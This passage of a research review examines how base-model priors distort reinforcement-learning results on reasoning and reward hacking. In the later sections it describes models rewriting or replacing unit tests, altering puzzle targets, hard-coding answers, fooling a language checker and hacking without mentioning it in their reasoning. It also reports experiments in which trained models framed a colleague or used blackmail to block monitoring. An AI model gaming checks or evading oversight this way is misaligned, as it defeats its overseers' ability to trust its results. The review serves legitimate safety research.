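A commenter on the LessWrong version of the audit, *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims*, pointed out that a better evaluation might also raise the trained models' scores. It could add 15 points to both the baseline and trained scores, for example, which would leave the gain unchanged. The auditors agreed that they should ideally have tested the trained models too, but as far as they knew, the weights hadn't been released. The audit is therefore good evidence that the reported gains are unreliable, but weaker evidence about their true size. For the random-reward result, the template measurements make it likely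 that most of the gain would disappear, because a trained model that has already adapted to the template would improve less when the template is removed.

Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues did test both in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025). They ran every model on the same software and hardware, chose suitable settings for each, and averaged over ten evaluations on the small tests and three on the larger ones. The table gives their results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and models made from it. The middle three are other groups' reinforcement-learning runs, and Oat-Zero is by Liu and colleagues.

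| Model | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 64.3% | 20.7% | 8.7% |
| SimpleRL-Zoo | 76.9% | 22.7% | 10.7% |
| LIMR | 76.5% | 30.7% | 7.8% |
| Oat-Zero | 79.4% | 28.0% | 8.8% |
| Alibaba's Instruct version | 82.9% | 15.7% | 10.7% |

Reinforcement learning with correct rewards improves this model by 12 to 15 points on MATH-500. On AIME 2025, the change is between −0.9 and +2.0 points, well within the noise. Hochlehnert and colleagues call this overfitting to older tests, although leaked problems or a harder exam could produce the same pattern. Not every model shows this pattern, since Open-Reasoner-Zero, trained from the general Qwen2.5-7B, rose from 0.0% to 15.7% on the 2025 exam.

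Gains from reinforcement learning were much less reliable for R1-Distill-1.5B, which DeepSeek had made by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on R1's reasoning. Open-RS3, a version trained with reinforcement learning, had a reported score of 46.7% on AIME 2024, but Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 29.7%, compared with 28.7% for the model it started from. DeepScaleR was the only version with clear improvements across the tests. AIME 2024 results also varied a lot between repeated evaluations of the same model, and changing the hardware could shift a model's score by up to eight points.

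Developers sometimes report lower scores than other researchers measure. In *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025) re-measured trained models in 14 comparisons. The published score was higher than theirs in eight, by up to 15.8 points, and lower in six, by up to 6.4 points. Some of the papers had used a different metric, so Tu and colleagues treat the gaps as a sign of how sensitive the scores are.

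A model can also raise its score by guessing more often, whatever the prompt. On a set of factual questions, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct left 2,492 unanswered, while a reasoning model of the same size and family left only 63 after reinforcement learning. On the questions both attempted, the first was right 17.4% of the time and the second 17.1%. A version with only supervised fine-tuning on reasoning did much the same as the second, so reinforcement learning isn't the only cause.

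Averaging many evaluations of one trained model does not show whether a second training run would give the same result. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) audited 15 papers on reasoning and found evidence from repeated training runs in only one.

### Majority votes, single examples and entropy

Three methods became known mainly through Qwen results, and all of them need few or no correct answers:

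- **Test-time reinforcement learning** trains on the test questions without their answers. The model answers each question many times, and the most common answer becomes the label. The labels can change as the model changes.
- **One-example reinforcement learning** trains on the same problem, with its correct answer, over and over.
- **Entropy minimization** trains the model to be more certain of its own responses, whether or not they are right.

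Shao and colleagues ran the first two on their ten models. Both worked consistently on Qwen but, with a few exceptions, produced little or no gain on Llama and OLMo 2. Wu and colleagues tested all three on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. In their results below, which show gains in percentage points, Operation is the set of KOR-Bench puzzles on which both models had gained from random rewards, and SynLogic is a collection of logic puzzles that both could barely solve at first.

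| Method | MATH-500: Qwen | MATH-500: Llama | Operation: Qwen | Operation: Llama | SynLogic: Qwen | SynLogic: Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct rewards, full training set | +30.2 | +6.1 | +55.2 | +15.6 | +41.1 | +20.2 |
| Test-time | +21.3 | +8.7 | +28.4 | +23.2 | +0.3 | 0.0 |
| One selected example | +24.4 | −2.2 | +42.0 | +8.8 | −0.7 | 0.0 |
| Entropy minimization | +30.0 | +5.8 | +40.0 | +13.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

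In mathematics, one-example training is the only one of the three methods that works on Qwen and fails on Llama. Entropy minimization gave Llama a small gain on MATH-500, but training with correct rewards gave it hardly more. All three methods help Llama on the Operation puzzles.

Test-time training raised Llama's accuracy on MATH-500 from 32.5% to 41.2%, a larger gain than correct rewards produced, although it had the advantage of training on the test questions themselves. Before training, the most common of Llama's 16 answers to each problem was already right on 46.3% of the problems. Llama could therefore have made the whole gain by giving its most common answer more consistently, without becoming able to solve any new problems.

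Testing on SynLogic distinguishes the methods much better than switching model families does. Correct rewards raised Qwen from 1.5% to 42.6% and Llama from 0.8% to 21.0%, and none of the other methods helped either model noticeably. A majority vote can't produce the right answer if the model almost never gives it, and neither can making the model more certain. Wu and colleagues found a similar split when they kept only part of the ordinary reward signal. Only penalizing wrong answers took Qwen to 68.7% on MATH-500 but left it at 1.5% on SynLogic. Only rewarding right answers took its SynLogic score to 24.8%.

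The Qwen results on MATH-500 also have the baseline problem. Wu and colleagues reported a starting score of 40.8% for Qwen2.5-7B, while Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 64.6% for the untrained model. One-example training ended at 65.2%, test-time training at 62.1%, and the random rewards from the same study at 57.5%. Against the higher baseline, one-example training gains only 0.6 points and the other two methods lower the score. Only the models trained with correct rewards, by entropy minimization, or on a fixed majority vote stay clearly above it. As with the audit of the seven papers, this comparison is weakened because nobody re-measured the trained models. Even so, the MATH-500 gain is poor evidence that one example can teach mathematics.

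The choice of example also mattered less than the original work suggested. Qwen2.5-7B reached 58.7% and 63.0% with randomly chosen examples, not far below the 65.2% it reached with an example the original selection method picked. Wu and colleagues presented these comparisons at ICLR in 2026, but both models date from 2024, and newer models could have different strengths.

### Whether reinforcement learning extends what a model can solve

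Even a gain over a fair baseline could reflect elicitation rather than new ability. Yue and colleagues argued in 2025 that RLVR mostly makes a model more efficient at finding solutions it could already produce. As Clay and colleagues summarize the argument, trained models do better with only a few attempts per problem, but their base models catch up as the number of attempts grows.

Suppose a base model solves one problem 30% of the time and another 2% of the time. After training, it solves the first 95% of the time and never solves the second. Its average pass@1 rises from 16% to 47.5%. With 256 attempts per problem, however, the base model will almost always solve both at least once, while the trained model can solve only the first. Training has raised pass@1 but reduced the number of problems the model can solve.

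Hochlehnert and colleagues looked for this kind of loss and concluded that it didn't occur consistently. Their results on AIME 2024 nevertheless fit the idea that base models catch up. The table gives the change from each model's starting point, in percentage points:

| Model | Training | pass@1 | pass@5 | pass@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR | Reinforcement learning | +9.0 | +0.6 | +0.2 |
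| II-Thought | Reinforcement learning | +2.5 | −3.5 | −3.6 |
| Open-RS3 | Reinforcement learning | +1.5 | −0.6 | +1.5 |
| s1.1-7B | Supervised, on R1's reasoning | +5.7 | +10.9 | +13.5 |

DeepScaleR's advantage is nearly gone after five attempts. s1.1-7B's advantage grows with more attempts, which would be expected if it had learned something from a stronger model's solutions that its starting model lacked. With only 30 problems, this is suggestive at best. On AIME 2025, DeepScaleR kept 2.2 points of its 4.4-point advantage after ten attempts.

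Other results count against the strong version of the argument. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) trained ten base models from several families. It reports that pass@k rose by 10 to 30 points and takes this as strong evidence that training does more than rerank existing responses. The strength of that evidence depends on *k*, because making a model's existing rare solutions more common also raises pass@k at moderate values of *k*. Tu and colleagues cite ProRL, a method with much longer training and periodic resets, which found solutions that sampling the base model didn't. Its gains were largest where the base model had been weak. Zhang and colleagues found pass@128 gains on longer problems, which are better evidence because the researchers knew all of their models' training data.

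Pass@k is also an imperfect measure of what a model can solve. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model given hundreds of attempts will get some right by luck. Some researchers count a response only if both its answer and its reasoning are correct. Tu and colleagues report that reinforcement learning often shows larger gains by this measure, but add that the written reasoning may not reflect how the model reached its answer.

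### Partial credit for one AIME problem

Clay and colleagues argue that the limit comes from all-or-nothing rewards. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on a single problem from AIME 2025, which asks for the number of pairs of integers from −100 to 100 that satisfy

$$12x^2-xy-6y^2=0$$

The left side factors into (3*x* + 2*y*)(4*x* − 3*y*). The first factor is zero for 67 pairs and the second for 51. Both counts include (0, 0), so the answer is 67 + 51 − 1 = 117. A sparse reward gave 1 for the right answer and 0 for anything else. A dense reward also gave partial credit if another language model judged that the response had reached any of five key steps.

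The experiment used the original model, a version fine-tuned on the correct solution, and a version fine-tuned to avoid it. The table gives the percentage of 128 responses that had the right answer.

| Starting model | No reinforcement learning | Sparse reward | Dense reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on the solution | 26.6% | 85.9% | 86.7% |
| Original | 3.9% | 10.2% | 92.2% |
| Fine-tuned to avoid it | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

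The original model did far better with the dense reward. Clay and colleagues also report that the model combined partial steps into valid solutions unlike the one they had used for fine-tuning. Dense reward also helped in a simpler experiment with the film quotation, where Qwen3-1.7B reached only 10% with the sparse reward but nearly 50% when near misses earned partial credit.

They present this as a refutation of the view that reinforcement learning can't go beyond a model's existing pass@k, but the numbers don't quite support that. A model that is right 3.9% of the time has a 99% chance of solving the problem at least once in 128 attempts, so by Yue and colleagues' standard, it could already solve the problem. The version that never gave the right answer before training would have been the real test, and it still never did afterward, although its average partial credit rose to about 0.6.

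The result is more useful as a warning about comparing model families. With a sparse reward, a model that starts at 4% can look unable to learn something that it learns easily with a better reward. Designing such a dense reward requires knowing the solution steps in advance, and here the model was trained and tested on the same problem. The experiment therefore shows that a good enough reward can teach a rare solution, but not whether the model would get better at similar problems.

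### Longer responses as a sign of reasoning

Researchers have also taken longer responses and phrases such as "wait" or "let me check" as signs that reinforcement learning is teaching a model to reason. Liu and colleagues found such phrases in nearly all the base models they examined, including DeepSeek-V3-Base, which R1-Zero was trained from. R1-Zero's responses include reflection more often than its base model's do, but the responses with reflection weren't necessarily more accurate than those without it.

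GRPO itself can make responses longer, because it divides each response's contribution by its length. If a wrong response has an advantage of −1, each token contributes −0.005 when the response has 200 tokens and −0.0005 when it has 2,000. The model can therefore reduce the per-token penalty for a wrong answer by writing more. Liu and colleagues removed this division, along with the division by the standard deviation, and wrong responses became much shorter while accuracy stayed about the same.

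Llama 3.2 3B showed the same effect after additional mathematical pretraining. With ordinary GRPO, its scores and response lengths rose together, which could easily be mistaken for the emergence of long reasoning. The corrected algorithm prevented most of the growth in length. Accuracy did improve, and by much more than without the extra pretraining, but response length was a poor indicator of the improvement.

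### When an old skill looks like generalization

Generalization normally means that training a model on one kind of problem improves its performance on another. That improvement is much less impressive if mid-training had already covered the second kind.

Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on GSM8K's grade-school word problems with the Qwen template, and its average accuracy on much harder tests nearly doubled. Training on GSM8K even worked better than training on a set of 57,000 varied problems that included competition questions. Taken alone, these results look like generalization from simple arithmetic to competition mathematics.

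But the model could already do much of the harder mathematics. Before any reinforcement learning, it averaged 33.1% on the same tests without the template and 24.2% with it. Training on the grade-school problems only had to reward the model for working properly under that template, and easy problems can do this as well as hard ones. When Liu and colleagues used the R1 template, which suits the model much less, narrow sets of questions led to lower final scores. Training on the same questions therefore seemed to generalize well or badly depending on the template. Liu and colleagues conclude that the training reinforced correct reasoning that was already there and added no new knowledge.

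Tu and colleagues describe a broader comparison by Cheng and colleagues that found a similar pattern. Models improved at mathematics, code and science, which pretraining data cover well, after reinforcement learning in a wider range of domains. For logic puzzles, simulation and tables, which the data cover less, meaningful gains came from training in the domain itself. Coverage may not fully explain the difference, because mathematics, code and science may also share more methods.

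Wu and colleagues found an odder case of transfer. Training Qwen2.5-7B on one selected SynLogic puzzle raised its score on the Operation puzzles, a different benchmark, by 42.0 points but didn't improve its score on SynLogic, presumably because the model already had more of the skill needed for Operation. The source of the gain is unclear, since none of the model's initial attempts at the selected puzzle were right, so it had nothing to learn from at first. It may have solved the puzzle occasionally later on.

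The researchers also trained both models on puzzles that the models could sometimes solve. The models soon learned to solve the training example and improved on other puzzles of the same type, but not on other types. If the researchers had tested only on Operation puzzles, the models would have seemed to learn general logic from one puzzle.

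## How a family's prior can create, hide or exaggerate reward hacking

A model's earlier training can distort findings about both reasoning and reward hacking. Reward hacking means earning reward in a way the designer didn't intend, without doing the task. To detect it, researchers need a measure of task performance that is separate from the reward.

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) introduces an environment with both a proxy reward and a true reward. The model receives two Python files, one with a Countdown number puzzle and a blank for the solution, and the other with the function that tests the solution. It returns edited versions of both files. The proxy reward, which the model trains on, is 1 if the returned test passes. The true reward, which the model never receives, is 1 only if the solution solves the original puzzle. A response is a hack if its proxy reward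 is 1 and its true reward is 0.

One puzzle was to make 57 from 6, 83, 96 and 10. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct couldn't find a solution, so it passed by changing the target to 175, which is 96 + 83 + 6 − 10. A trained version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct passed by replacing the test with a function that always returns True.

No model can hack a random reward, because every response has the same chance of earning it. A model can hack other spurious rewards, and its accuracy may rise as it does so. One example is a reward for any response that contains the word "python". Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B writes code in 65% of its answers, and Shao and colleagues measured its accuracy as 60.9% with code and 28.0% without it. If training on this reward made the model always write code and changed nothing else, its accuracy would rise from 49.4% to 60.9%. The share of responses that earn the reward with a wrong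 answer would also rise, from 25.4% to 39.1%. A study that measured only accuracy or only hacking would therefore be misleading.

### When a faulty reward looks harmless

In this example, a response has a 65% chance of triggering the faulty reward, so in a group of 16 rollouts about ten earn it, and the chance that none does is about one in 20 million. The model will learn to write code almost at once. This lowers its accuracy only if it is less accurate with code than with prose. If we swap the two accuracies, so that code is right 28.0% of the time and prose 60.9%, the same training lowers overall accuracy from 39.5% to 28.0%. The rewards look identical in both cases. A researcher who tested only the first model could conclude that the faulty reward was harmless or even useful.

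Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested such rewards in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* by training OLMo 3 7B and Qwen3-1.7B on sums like 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. With an accurate checker, the models' accuracy rose from about 20% to about 90%. The researchers then made the checker also accept any response that contained a chosen keyword.

With "Certainly" as the keyword, the model put the word at the start of its answer and mostly kept reasoning correctly, but it stopped improving too early. With "python", it began to write code followed by an invented output. For the sum above, it gave −33.054 instead of 79.637. *Checking the Checkers* reports final accuracies of 64.3% for "Certainly" and 0.6% for "python", against 85.6% for the accurate checker.

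Shao and colleagues had rewarded the same word, and both of their Qwen2.5-Math models improved. Model family alone can't explain the difference, since Egashira and colleagues also used a Qwen model. Writing code that never runs is poorly suited to long decimal sums, while many MATH-500 problems need only a short calculation.

Egashira and colleagues measure how well a trigger fits the task with a quantity they call conditional advantage:

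$$C_t=\mathbb{E}\big[A^{*}(y)\,\big|\,y\text{ contains }t\big]$$

This is the average advantage $A^{*}(y)$ that responses *y* containing the trigger *t* would have under a perfect checker. A positive value means that responses with the trigger are better than average. For code in Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, Shao and colleagues' figures give roughly (0.609 − 0.494)/0.5, or +0.23. The value is approximate because it pools all the problems instead of comparing responses to the same problem.

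In repeats of the experiment with many three-word triggers, the outcome depended on this value and on how common the trigger was before training. Common triggers led to collapse when the value was negative and to a plateau when it was positive. Rare triggers faded away when the value was negative but could still spread when it was positive, because the model learned them along with correct answers. Both quantities are part of the model's prior on a particular task, so a test on one model family can't show that a faulty checker is safe for another.

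The checker's initial error rate doesn't reliably predict the results of training either. When the checker accepted wrong answers close to the right one, training plateaued. When it accepted them only on one side of the right answer, it made fewer errors at first, but the results were worse, especially for OLMo.

Random errors in the reward can also affect families differently. In the experiment by Lv and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B lost little performance when 40% of the questions had inverted rewards, but *Checking the Checkers* reports that Llama 3.1 8B collapsed at 30%, a level at which theory predicts only slower learning. The review also found that 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used a Qwen model, so the general impression that RLVR tolerates bad rewards is based largely on one family. None of these experiments varied mid-training, so any link between mid-training and Qwen's tolerance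 is inferred from the difference between families. Zhu and Kang found that many of the "incorrect" labels were right, so a reward may also look harmless because it is less faulty than researchers think.

Two families may also find different ways around the same checker. Egashira and colleagues used a checker that rejected every answer in English, including correct ones. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, while OLMo learned to insert repetitive English words that confused the language-detection software. Both became more accurate at arithmetic, so accuracy alone would not have revealed that OLMo was fooling the checker. Qwen's Chinese training data is the obvious explanation for the difference, but nobody tested this explanation.

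### When a model looks resistant

A model can avoid hacking simply because it never happens to produce a hack that works. If each rollout has a probability *p* of containing one, the chance of at least one reward for hacking in *N* rollouts is

$$1-(1-p)^N$$

Khalifa and colleagues trained on 4,000 puzzles for five epochs with eight rollouts per puzzle, or up to 160,000 rollouts per run. Suppose one model would produce a working hack once in 10,000 responses and another once in a million. If training didn't change these rates, the first would produce about 16 hacks and almost certainly earn a reward for at least one. The second would have only a 15% chance of earning even one reward. A single reward might not be enough for a model to learn the hack, since later updates could undo its effect. The second model would look much safer, although it might adopt a hack just as readily if it found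 one.

The film quotation that Clay and colleagues used is an extreme case. Qwen3-8B never produced the quotation in 10,000 samples and never learned it. But after fine-tuning raised the quotation's probability to 42.8%, the same model learned to produce it every time.

Khalifa and colleagues first applied GRPO to eight models without showing them any hacks. Only Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B learned to hack. The results don't support attributing this to the additional code in the Coder models' training, because at 7B the Coder model hacked and the Qwen2.5 Instruct model didn't, but the reverse was true at 3B.

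They then fine-tuned the six models that hadn't hacked, using 15,599 solutions by OpenAI's o4-mini, about 1.2% of which contained hacks. After the same reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B hacked in over 96% of responses in the final evaluation, while Llama 3.1 8B Instruct stayed near zero. *Checking the Checkers* cites this as evidence that a model's prior determines whether it finds an exploit.

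That may be right, but the experiment doesn't show which part of Llama's prior was responsible. Khalifa and colleagues suggest differences in pretraining or post-training, but they test neither. Llama may also have learned little from the demonstrations. If it had copied the hacks at the 1.2% rate in its fine-tuning data, 160,000 rollouts would have included about 1,900 hacks, which is plenty to learn from.

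Other results from the same study are evidence against Llama models being generally resistant to hacking. The smaller Llama 3.2 3B hacked less than 20% of the time after the original fine-tuning. Khalifa and colleagues then fine-tuned on sets of 2,000 examples, with hacks in 5%, 10% or 20% of them, and the model's hacking rate rose to about 80% with each set. Qwen2.5-3B reached only about 19% with the 5% set and 45–52% with the others. The 5% set had only 100 hacks, fewer than the roughly 187 in the original data, so the proportion of hacks seems to matter more than the number. They ran this comparison only on 3B models, so we don't know whether the 8B Llama would also have hacked more.

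*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) provides a clearer example of apparent resistance. The researchers, at the UK AI Security Institute, trained two OLMo 3 models and two of OpenAI's open GPT-OSS models on competitive programming tasks with three loopholes, one of which was to exit the program before the tests ran. All four models had already been trained on documents describing the loopholes. With no hints in the prompt, both OLMo models learned to hack and neither GPT-OSS model did. When the prompt described the loopholes and included an instruction not to use them, all four models learned to use them anyway.

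The GPT-OSS models were therefore able to hack and could learn it from the reward, but they were too unlikely to try it. The OLMo result also depended on the settings. To get the models trained on documents to hack without hints, Golechha and colleagues had to use larger groups of rollouts and raise GRPO's upper clipping limit. With smaller groups, OLMo might have looked resistant too.

A model may also hack without mentioning it in its reasoning. When Golechha and colleagues added a KL penalty, the OLMo models more often tried to solve the problem honestly in their reasoning and then submitted a hack. A monitor that searched only the reasoning would have missed many of these hacks.

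A short test can give the same false reassurance even when no training is involved. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), models played ten games of Wordle in a row, with a memory of earlier games and a way to find the hidden answer. They often needed several games to discover the hack, and once they used it, they almost always used it again. A test of one or two games would have found much less hacking.

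### When earlier training supplied the hack

The opposite mistake is to credit reinforcement learning with discovering a hack that the model had already learned. Suppose a model has a 1.2% chance of hacking after fine-tuning. A check of 100 responses before reinforcement learning has a 30% chance of finding no hacks, but a training step with 32 prompts and eight rollouts per prompt has a 95% chance of including at least one. Hacking can then spread from almost no responses to almost all of them, and someone who examined only the reinforcement learning stage would probably conclude that the model had invented the hack in response to the reward.

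Khalifa and colleagues showed that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct learned to hack because its fine-tuning data contained a small number of hacks, which o4-mini had produced without being asked to. Qwen didn't learn to hack without the fine-tuning, or when they removed only the hacks from the data. With the hacks removed, its true reward rose to about 0.78. Hacks can easily get into such data because developers often keep any teacher-model solution that passes the tests, and successful hacks pass too.

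The form of the hack may also indicate where it came from. After fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct almost always rewrote the test, as some of o4-mini's solutions had. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which had seen no demonstrations, always changed the puzzle instead. The models also differ in size, so this comparison is only suggestive.

Reward hacking also carried over to HumanEval, a set of programming problems. Khalifa and colleagues showed the models some of the tests and used another model to judge which passing solutions were hacks. The share judged to be hacks rose from 3% to 38% in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and from 4% to 41% in Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. The models now typically hard-coded the expected answers instead of changing the tests. These results cover only Qwen models, so they don't show whether other families would generalize the same way.

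*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, a November 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, came closer to mid-training than fine-tuning on demonstrations does. As Golechha and colleagues describe it, in one version of the experiment the researchers trained a model on synthetic articles, papers and blog posts that described reward hacks but were not worked examples of them. They then trained the model with reinforcement learning on some of Anthropic's own coding tasks, which were vulnerable to those hacks.

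Golechha and colleagues tested whether the results hold for models and data that outsiders can inspect. They generated about 70,000 such documents and trained the OLMo models on them at the end of mid-training. When asked general questions about reward hacking, the models trained on the documents mentioned one of the three hacks 25–30% of the time, compared with 0–7% for the original models. When the prompt didn't describe the hacks, these models hacked very rarely before reinforcement learning, and the original models never did. Reinforcement learning then made the OLMo models hack reliably.

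This is the most direct evidence that text added around the mid-training stage can prepare a model to hack. But the added training consisted entirely of these documents, which would make up at most a small share of a real mid-training mix. The control runs kept the documents and closed the loopholes, so they don't show what OLMo would have learned without the documents. The contrast with GPT-OSS is even harder to interpret, because those models had already been through OpenAI's full post-training before they were trained on the documents.

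In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) compared reinforcement learning with and without planted documents. They trained Llama 3.3 70B Instruct on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as acceptable, mixed equally with ordinary pretraining text. They then ran reinforcement learning on coding problems with deliberately wrong tests and a prompt that hinted at how to cheat. Llama often learned to hack without the documents, but with them it learned faster and more reliably, and nearly every run was hacking after 10 to 15 steps. However, the experiment started from a finished Instruct model. The documents also both described the hacks and approved of them, so we can't tell whether the description or the approval helped more.

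These studies show by intervention that demonstrations and descriptions of hacks can affect later reinforcement learning. None of them altered the mathematics, code or synthetic solutions that distinguish Qwen's mid-training from Llama's, so the idea that Qwen's ordinary mid-training makes it more likely to hack than Llama is still an inference from differences between finished models.

### Hacks that appear in every family

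Some hacks may need no special preparation, because every model has trained on a great deal of code and tests. Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, let models rewrite the function that tested their solutions to LeetCode programming problems. They didn't suggest this to the models or train them on examples of it. After reinforcement learning, every model hacked most of the time:

| Model | Hacking rate |
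|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 99.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | 79.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 78.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 75.2% |

From the first step, the Phi and Llama models tried to rewrite the tests in a large fraction of their responses. Most of these attempts failed because the new tests still checked the answer, and the models' solutions didn't pass. The models then spent about 15 steps trying to solve the problems properly. When that earned little reward, they went back to rewriting the tests, this time with print statements that couldn't fail. Wu and Tang saw the same sequence with five random seeds for each model.

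Llama 3.2 3B Instruct also appears in Khalifa and colleagues' experiments, so we can see how much its hacking rate depends on the setup:

| Task | Earlier examples of hacking | Hacking rate |
|---|---|---|
| Countdown-Code | None | Did not learn to hack |
| Countdown-Code | 1.2% of 15,599 | Below 20% |
| Countdown-Code | 5–20% of 2,000 | About 80% |
| LeetCode | None | 78.9% |

The same model looks resistant to hacking in the first row and highly prone to it in the last, so any ranking of families based on one environment is unreliable.

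Wu and Tang attribute the return to hacking to a shortage of rewards for honest solutions, and they tested this explanation. On easier problems, Phi-4-mini kept finding honest solutions, while Llama, which solved fewer, still turned to hacking. When they limited how many correct solutions could count towards each update, both models turned to hacking sooner.

GRPO helps explain why, since it gives a rare success a larger advantage. A hack that is the only success in a group of 16 has an advantage of 3.9, but if 12 honest solutions also succeed, its advantage falls to 0.48. GRPO therefore reinforces any hack a model finds much more strongly when the model is bad at the task.

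More code in mid-training could increase hacking by making a model more familiar with test files and how to change them, but it could also reduce hacking by helping the model solve problems honestly. *Kevin* (2025), which describes models trained to write fast code for graphics processors, is consistent with the second effect. A 7B model based on Qwen often copied the reference implementation it was meant to improve. The developers switched to the stronger QwQ-32B to prevent this, but it still sometimes optimized only the simple operations and left the important ones unchanged.

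Models that share pretraining can still differ in how much they reward hack. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) compared DeepSeek-V3 with DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which have the same architecture and pretraining, and found more hacking in R1-Zero, whose post-training was dominated by reinforcement learning. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because the models differ in their whole post-training, but it does show that a difference in hacking can arise after mid-training.

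### From hacking to wider misalignment

Models that learn to hack coding tests sometimes also behave badly in unrelated situations, which is called emergent misalignment. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* reported this for Anthropic's models. According to a later post, *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, the effect was strong and consistent across all the evaluations, and included sabotage and cooperation with malicious users.

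Golechha and colleagues found a much less consistent effect in open models, and most of it came from two tests. In one, the model works as a trading assistant and can gain influence by framing a human colleague for breaking the rules. In the other, it can use blackmail to stop the introduction of a system that would monitor it. The table shows how often models that had learned to hack did each of these things. Where it gives two figures, they come from separate runs.

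| Model | Source of knowledge about the hacks | Framed a colleague | Disrupted monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | Documents | 65%, 39% | 4%, 10% |
| OLMo 3 7B | Prompt | 18%, 18% | 1%, 2% |
| OLMo 3 32B | Documents | 25%, 15% | 9%, 15% |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | Prompt | 27% | 7% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | Prompt | 4% | 18% |

The OLMo models more often framed the colleague, and GPT-OSS 20B more often disrupted monitoring. The rows for prompts come from the most misaligned runs, so they don't represent typical rates. GPT-OSS 120B was barely more misaligned after learning to hack from prompts. After training with both documents and prompts, it was less misaligned than its baseline.

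Hacking didn't cause all the misalignment in the table. OLMo 3 7B also became somewhat more misaligned when Golechha and colleagues closed the loopholes, so its increase is less certain than the 32B model's. The documents made OLMo 3 32B and GPT-OSS 120B more misaligned before any reinforcement learning. A researcher who measured misalignment only at the end of training could mistake the documents' effect for an effect of hacking.

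The difference between OLMo and GPT-OSS could also come from post-training. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes reasoning models rewarded for incorrect answers. They became misaligned in many areas, and the effect was substantially larger in versions without safety training. The paper suggests that the initial model matters more in reinforcement learning, where it generates its own training responses, than in supervised fine-tuning. This fits the GPT-OSS results, since OpenAI had already post-trained those models, while the OLMo models had only instruction tuning. But nobody has compared OLMo and GPT-OSS after the same safety training.

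Jose and Stastny found that Llama 3.3 70B became clearly more misaligned when it learned to hack. When they used inoculation prompting, which means telling the model during training that hacking is acceptable in this case, the model still hacked, but its misalignment score stayed close to that of models that had never learned to hack. Golechha and colleagues saw no clear benefit from inoculation prompting in OLMo 3 7B. The two experiments also used different tasks and settings, so the model family may not be the reason for the different results.

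Jose and Stastny had hoped that documents approving of hacking would protect Llama in the same way. The approach seemed to work before reinforcement learning, when the model described hacking favorably, defended that view in debate and approved of its own hacks. After it learned to hack, however, its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across four runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 across five runs without the documents. Jose and Stastny suspect that the documents strengthened an existing association between hacking and bad behaviour instead of replacing it. Documents that linked hacking to unrelated ethical views did work as intended, since models that learned to hack then expressed those views. Planted text can therefore change how a model generalizes from hacking, but the model's earlier statements about hacking don't reliably predict the direction of the change.

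A lack of misalignment, like a lack of hacking, can be misleading. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* reports no misaligned behaviour or reasoning on a subset of Anthropic's tests. But the model rarely hacked successfully in any of the training environments, so there were few rewarded hacks that could have led to wider misalignment.

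## Controls that separate the reward's effect from the prior's

The outcome of a reasoning or reward-hacking study depends on both the reward and what the model already tended to do. Researchers can separate the two by repeating the experiment with one thing changed. In the 2026 summary of their ICML paper, Shao and colleagues recommend testing methods on diverse model families and including spurious-reward runs as diagnostic controls. They were more tentative in 2025, when they wrote that future research "should possibly be validated on diverse models".

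| Control | What changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Random rewards | The reward no longer depends on the response | Model, prompts, algorithm, number of steps |
| Format-only rewards | The reward depends only on layout | Model, prompts, algorithm, number of steps |
| Best prompt | The prompt, with no training at all | Model and test |
| New problems | The test | Model and training run |
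| Second family | Nearly everything about the model | Reward, prompts, algorithm |
| Checkpoints around mid-training | Mid-training data, and usually the learning rate | Architecture, size, pretraining |
| Repeated seeds | Chance | Everything else |

### Random and format-only rewards

Mao and colleagues proved that a gain from random-reward training can't come from feedback about correct answers if nothing in training depends on whether answers are correct, including the choice of prompts and the decision to stop. Under that condition, swapping the answer checker for any other leaves the probability of every possible training run unchanged. The proof doesn't cover choosing the best run afterwards, which requires the correct answers.

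If random rewards raise the score, the model can get some of the gain without correct feedback. That part could come from memorized answers, a useful habit or recovery from a bad prompt. The correct reward may also have taught the model something.

Mao and colleagues also trained SmolLM2-1.7B, a small open model from Hugging Face, on generated arithmetic. From a starting score of 3.0%, two runs with correct rewards reached 54% and 78%, while eight runs with random rewards ended between 2.0% and 7.5%. This contrast doesn't show whether the correct rewards taught the model arithmetic or were just much better at bringing out arithmetic it already knew.

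The two runs should also differ only in the reward. Mao and colleagues gave an extra term in the training loss a weight of 0.01 in their random-reward runs and zero in their correct-reward runs, so their comparison changes both the reward and the loss. The extra term's effect may be small.

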